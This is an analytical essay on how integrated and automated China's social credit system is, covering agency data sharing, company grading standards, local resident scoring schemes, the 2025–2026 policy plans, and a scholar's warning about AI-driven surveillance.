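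Creemers found one automatic function in the central system. Departments kept lists of those who needed closer attention but had done nothing serious enough for a blacklist, and software flagged any name with three or more entries. If the tax office, the food regulator and the labour bureau each listed the same restaurant chain over a mild complaint, the software would flag it, though each department may not have known about the other two complaints. The software only counts entries and doesn't predict what the chain will do, and it can flag the chain only if all three departments send in their lists.

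He also judged that the system was not primarily political. The police and propaganda authorities had only limited supporting roles. He wrote that the government already had "much more targeted and scary tools" against separatism or subversion. In the full paper, *China's Social Credit System* (2018), he called social credit "a relatively crude tool" despite official hopes for big data and artificial intelligence, but added that this might change.

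### Are the records joined?

The system is only partly integrated and automated, and the best evidence is about companies. In 2020 Schaefer and her colleagues at the consultancy Trivium China compared the databases of ten national agencies with the central files on the government's Credit China website. The central files included 89% of the blacklist records from the customs and tax administrations, about 25% from the transport ministry, 20% from the industry ministry and none from the housing ministry.

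The central files included about 89% of the companies listed by customs and tax combined, about 25% of those listed by the transport ministry, and none of those listed by the housing ministry. The housing ministry could still punish a property developer on its own list, but officials at other agencies who checked only the central files would not have known the developer was listed.

MERICS, citing Schaefer's study, later reported that only 10 to 25% of the records on various sectoral blacklists reached the central databases. That range fits the weaker ministries, but Schaefer's own figures ran from zero to about 90%, so quoting only the lower range makes the system look less integrated than it was.

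For its other findings, MERICS drew on 1,456 national and provincial documents from 2003 to 2020, about 1,000 city documents, and local data from 28 model cities that were testing the system. Some of these cities used the official data portal, while others periodically uploaded spreadsheets, sometimes as news items or images. When a blacklist is published as an image, another city's database can't easily match the names in it.

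The obstacles were partly bureaucratic. Chinese departments are notoriously reluctant to share information, and the 47 institutions involved did not agree on what counted as credit or how to record it. By 2020, according to Schaefer, at least 100 government bodies had commissioned their own credit platforms, while many small cities had not yet built even basic ones. A common technical standard let these platforms exchange records whatever hardware they ran on, but it did not require departments to share them. MERICS found that a foreign company's serious offence appeared on one official platform but was missing from another that should also have listed it.

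Cities also collected a lot of data that was of little use. Many model cities reported holding more than a billion pieces of information, yet MERICS estimated that even they generated at most one or two pieces of real credit data per resident. Beijing's way of rating cities may have encouraged this. Chen and Grossklags explain in *Algorithmic regulation at the city level in China* (2025) that a central government body ranks cities every month on their credit work, and 28 of the 100 points depend on the collection, accuracy and security of data.

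For private individuals, most of the sharing that matters happens through the judgment defaulter list, which MERICS thought already worked effectively. Between 70 and 90% of blacklistings in the 28 cities were for judgment default. The cities had blacklisted just over 700,000 people and companies, equal to about 0.5% of their combined population. The share of residents blacklisted must have been smaller, since the total includes companies.

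The government has since tried to close the gaps. In March 2025 the Party and the State Council issued a guideline with 23 measures for a credit system with unified rules that would cover every type of entity. According to the State Council of China, the National Development and Reform Commission acknowledged that regulatory frameworks were still inconsistent and that departments were not sharing enough information. The commission also promised to guard against collecting too much information.

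Two days later the commission's deputy director, Li Chunlin, told reporters that the national platform held over 80.7 billion records from 180 million business entities, or about 450 per business, according to Xinhua's *China enhances social credit system to boost high-quality development* (2025). Given MERICS's experience with the model cities, this large total is weak evidence that officials can find and use the right record. Experts quoted by Xinhua still hoped that the guideline would deal with data silos.

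In spring 2026 the State Council General Office told departments, in a further plan, the *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (2026), to copy the relevant company data into the national platform instead of leaving it in their own systems. The platform also collects departments' ratings of companies, but it may pass on a rating only if the department that supplied it consents, so a ministry can apparently still prevent its ratings from being shared.

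Hoffman's brief also described a merger of government and market data. In 2020 this merger lagged well behind data sharing among government agencies, and Schaefer noted that officials had not yet defined which market information they wanted. The 2026 plan encourages private credit agencies to use the government's ratings in their own, and online platforms to send more customers to companies with good records. It also encourages the platforms to set up joint restrictions on companies with bad records. If they do, a seller penalized by a regulator could face restrictions on several shopping sites. The plan concerns companies and does not open shoppers' purchase histories to the government.

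### Do machines decide?

In 2020 Schaefer knew of no case in which software had collected evidence and penalised a company without an official stepping in. Inspectors and civil servants still entered the records by hand, and the company files had no input channel for facial recognition or social media feeds.

Software helped officials choose where to inspect. In an industrial zone in Changshu, for example, regulators monitored factories' emissions, sewage and power consumption in real time. An abnormal reading led to an inspection, and the inspector decided whether the factory had broken the rules. If the inspector issued a penalty, it went into the factory's credit file.

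MERICS expected blacklisting to remain a manual process. It pointed to the Administrative Penalties Law, which the legislature revised in January 2021, apparently so that a human would evaluate digitally collected evidence. MERICS thought Chinese authorities were well aware of the dangers of automating such decisions.

Chinese authorities have been more willing to automate the grading of companies. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Specifications for comprehensive evaluation of public credit* (2025), a national standard in force since June 2025, covers companies registered in China, though evaluators of other entities may use it for reference. Software weights a company's court records, penalties, inspection results, broken contracts, patents and awards, adds them up into a score, and converts the score into one of nine grades from A to D. Serious penalties, such as a forced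 closure, count for three years and ordinary ones for one year.

Officials made many of the judgements that go into a company's grade, although the standard says the result should contain no subjective judgement. A company receives a D if an agency has blacklisted it for serious untrustworthiness, so the software gives the lowest grade because of a decision officials have already made. At higher grades, an inspector who treats one firm more harshly than its competitors will also tend to lower that firm's grade. The formula also includes the credit standing of directors, senior managers and whoever controls the company, so a manager's personal debts may count against the firm.

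The grades help determine which companies officials inspect. Zhejiang province used a credit risk model to sort about 2.65 million companies, classing 186,000 as high risk, and Chen and Grossklags report that regulators there used the model in 220,787 inspections. The assessment is automated, but an official must still find a violation. Officials inspect companies with bad grades far more often. Chen and Grossklags also found that Zhejiang and Guangzhou had not fully disclosed what supervision each grade brought, so a company may struggle to find out what its grade means.

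Under the 2026 plan, companies can dispute a grade with the department that issued it, and a company that has corrected an offence can apply for credit repair through the Credit China website. The website forwards the application to the department that recorded the offence, where officials decide whether to approve it.

Some cities also use software to score residents, with milder consequences. Changde, in Hunan province, adds 20 points for a charitable donation and deducts 30 for smoking where it is banned, a calculation simple enough to do on paper. Hangzhou seems to use a more complex model and has a big data laboratory to refine it, but keeps the details secret.

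### Is there one score?

A company in China has several ratings. According to China Daily (2026), the tax authorities rated 54.67 million businesses in 2026 and gave 14.4% of them an A. Other regulators and many cities issue their own ratings. The National Development and Reform Commission also gives companies a comprehensive grade, which they could not look up in 2020.

Local ratings have been hard to compare. Zhejiang required 850 points out of 1,000 for an "excellent" rating, while one city in Hunan required only 800. In *Comprehensive Score*, Zumholz (2025) still described the new national benchmark as region-specific. A company with branches in two provinces could therefore be rated excellent in one and good in the other for the same behavior.

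The 2026 plan would bring these ratings closer together. Government evaluations are in principle to use four levels, from A to D, and ministries must include the commission's comprehensive grade when they rate companies. Each ministry chooses how much weight to give that grade, within one limit. For example, if the commission gives a food manufacturer a D, the food regulator can give it a B but not an A. Ministries must also clear up local rating schemes that don't follow national rules by the end of 2026.

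China is therefore moving towards a common scale for companies, with one general grade underneath the specialised ones. This is closer to a single company score than anything Creemers described in 2018. Courts and regulators still run their separate blacklists, and Schaefer found that a low grade alone does not put a company on a blacklist.

There is no comparable national grade for individuals. Chen and Grossklags identified 56 local schemes for scoring residents, 55 run by cities and one by the province of Hainan, all launched between 2017 and 2022. Rewards include parking discounts, deposit-free library loans, and hospital treatment before payment. The rules often don't mention penalties for a low score.

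MERICS found that few residents had shown much interest. About 60,000 people had joined in Wuhu, or 1.5% of the population, and about 5% had activated an account in Xiamen. Hangzhou had reached 15%, with 1.87 million users, and even fewer used their scores regularly. Hangzhou has since passed five million registered users, or about two-fifths of the population if the city's population has not changed. Uptake may therefore no longer be low in every scheme, although some registered users may have opened the app only once.

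MERICS considered the schemes voluntary, but Chen and Grossklags classed them as mandatory because they are aimed at all adults who live and work in a city. The enrolment figures fit MERICS's description better, at least for schemes that require people to activate an account.

Chen and Grossklags give a more interesting reason not to take comfort from the lack of a national score. Ten cities agreed in 2022 to work towards recognising one another's scores. If enough cities recognised each other's scores, a resident's score could count across the country even if Beijing never issued a national one. For now, residents would mainly gain access to discounts in other cities, and the cities would first have to reconcile very different scoring rules.

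### What could officials do with joined records?

Hoffman did not think findings like Creemers's settled the matter. The two knew something of each other's views, since Creemers had thanked her, among others, for conversations that helped his research. In her October 2018 article, Hoffman wrote that social credit "comes with coercion built in", in answer to the view that it expressed a healthy wish to administer an enormous and chaotic country better. Because the Party's aim was control, as she had argued in the brief, she thought a system that worked well for ordinary purposes would also work well for political ones.

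Her argument is strongest on the sharing of records. A food inspector who can see a company's tax fraud through a shared record can also see its political offence, once an official has recorded one. But her argument is mostly about the Party's purpose, which is a poor guide to how much of the system works. In 2018, coercion may have been part of the design even though the housing ministry's records were still not reaching the central files.

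Officials have also misused social credit with little more than a blacklist, as in the threats to parents in Inner Mongolia. During the Covid-19 outbreak, the model city of Anqing blacklisted a resident for "causing panic" after they posted a video of an ambulance taking away a suspected patient. Other cities blacklisted people for not wearing a mask. MERICS notes that Chinese media criticised several of the pandemic listings as arbitrary. It also cites a newspaper survey in which 83.9% of respondents were afraid of being blacklisted without knowing it.

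Clearer national rules should prevent some of this, but they may create a different danger. Creemers (2020) expected a forthcoming social credit law to rein in local governments, confine blacklists to serious offences and make it easier to get off them. He also expected the law to centralise the system, and warned that this, together with the growth of surveillance during the pandemic, would increase the state's capacity for "pervasive and intrusive social control". A well-run national database would have made it harder for Anqing to invent an offence, but it would also mean that any offence Beijing chose to recognise had consequences across the country.

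Work on the social credit law has been slow. The planning commission held a symposium on it in November 2019, and officials had a first draft for internal review in December 2020. Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026) highlighted laws from the legislature's agenda on subjects such as social assistance, healthcare security and finance. The State Council's 2026 plan for companies still called for work on a legal framework for credit evaluation.

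Chinese scholars are now discussing what artificial intelligence could add to the system. In October 2026 Lin Jianxing, a doctoral candidate in law at Sichuan University, published a study of AI in "social rating", a term that covers more than the credit system. According to IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026), which relayed a South China Morning Post report, Lin described systems that turn people's online and offline activities into scores and use those scores to predict behaviour. He thought the systems could help governments spot risks and distribute resources, but warned that without strict limits on data and on official power, detailed profiles of citizens could turn a tool for managing risk into one for watching behaviour. Even a rating with no direct legal effect might influence someone's access to loans or healthcare.

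Lin's study is better evidence of a risk than of a working national system. He described social credit itself as fragmented. One of his examples is a platform in Anhui province that combines databases to find people on low incomes and deliver welfare to them. The service is useful, and it depends on the government knowing a good deal about poor households.
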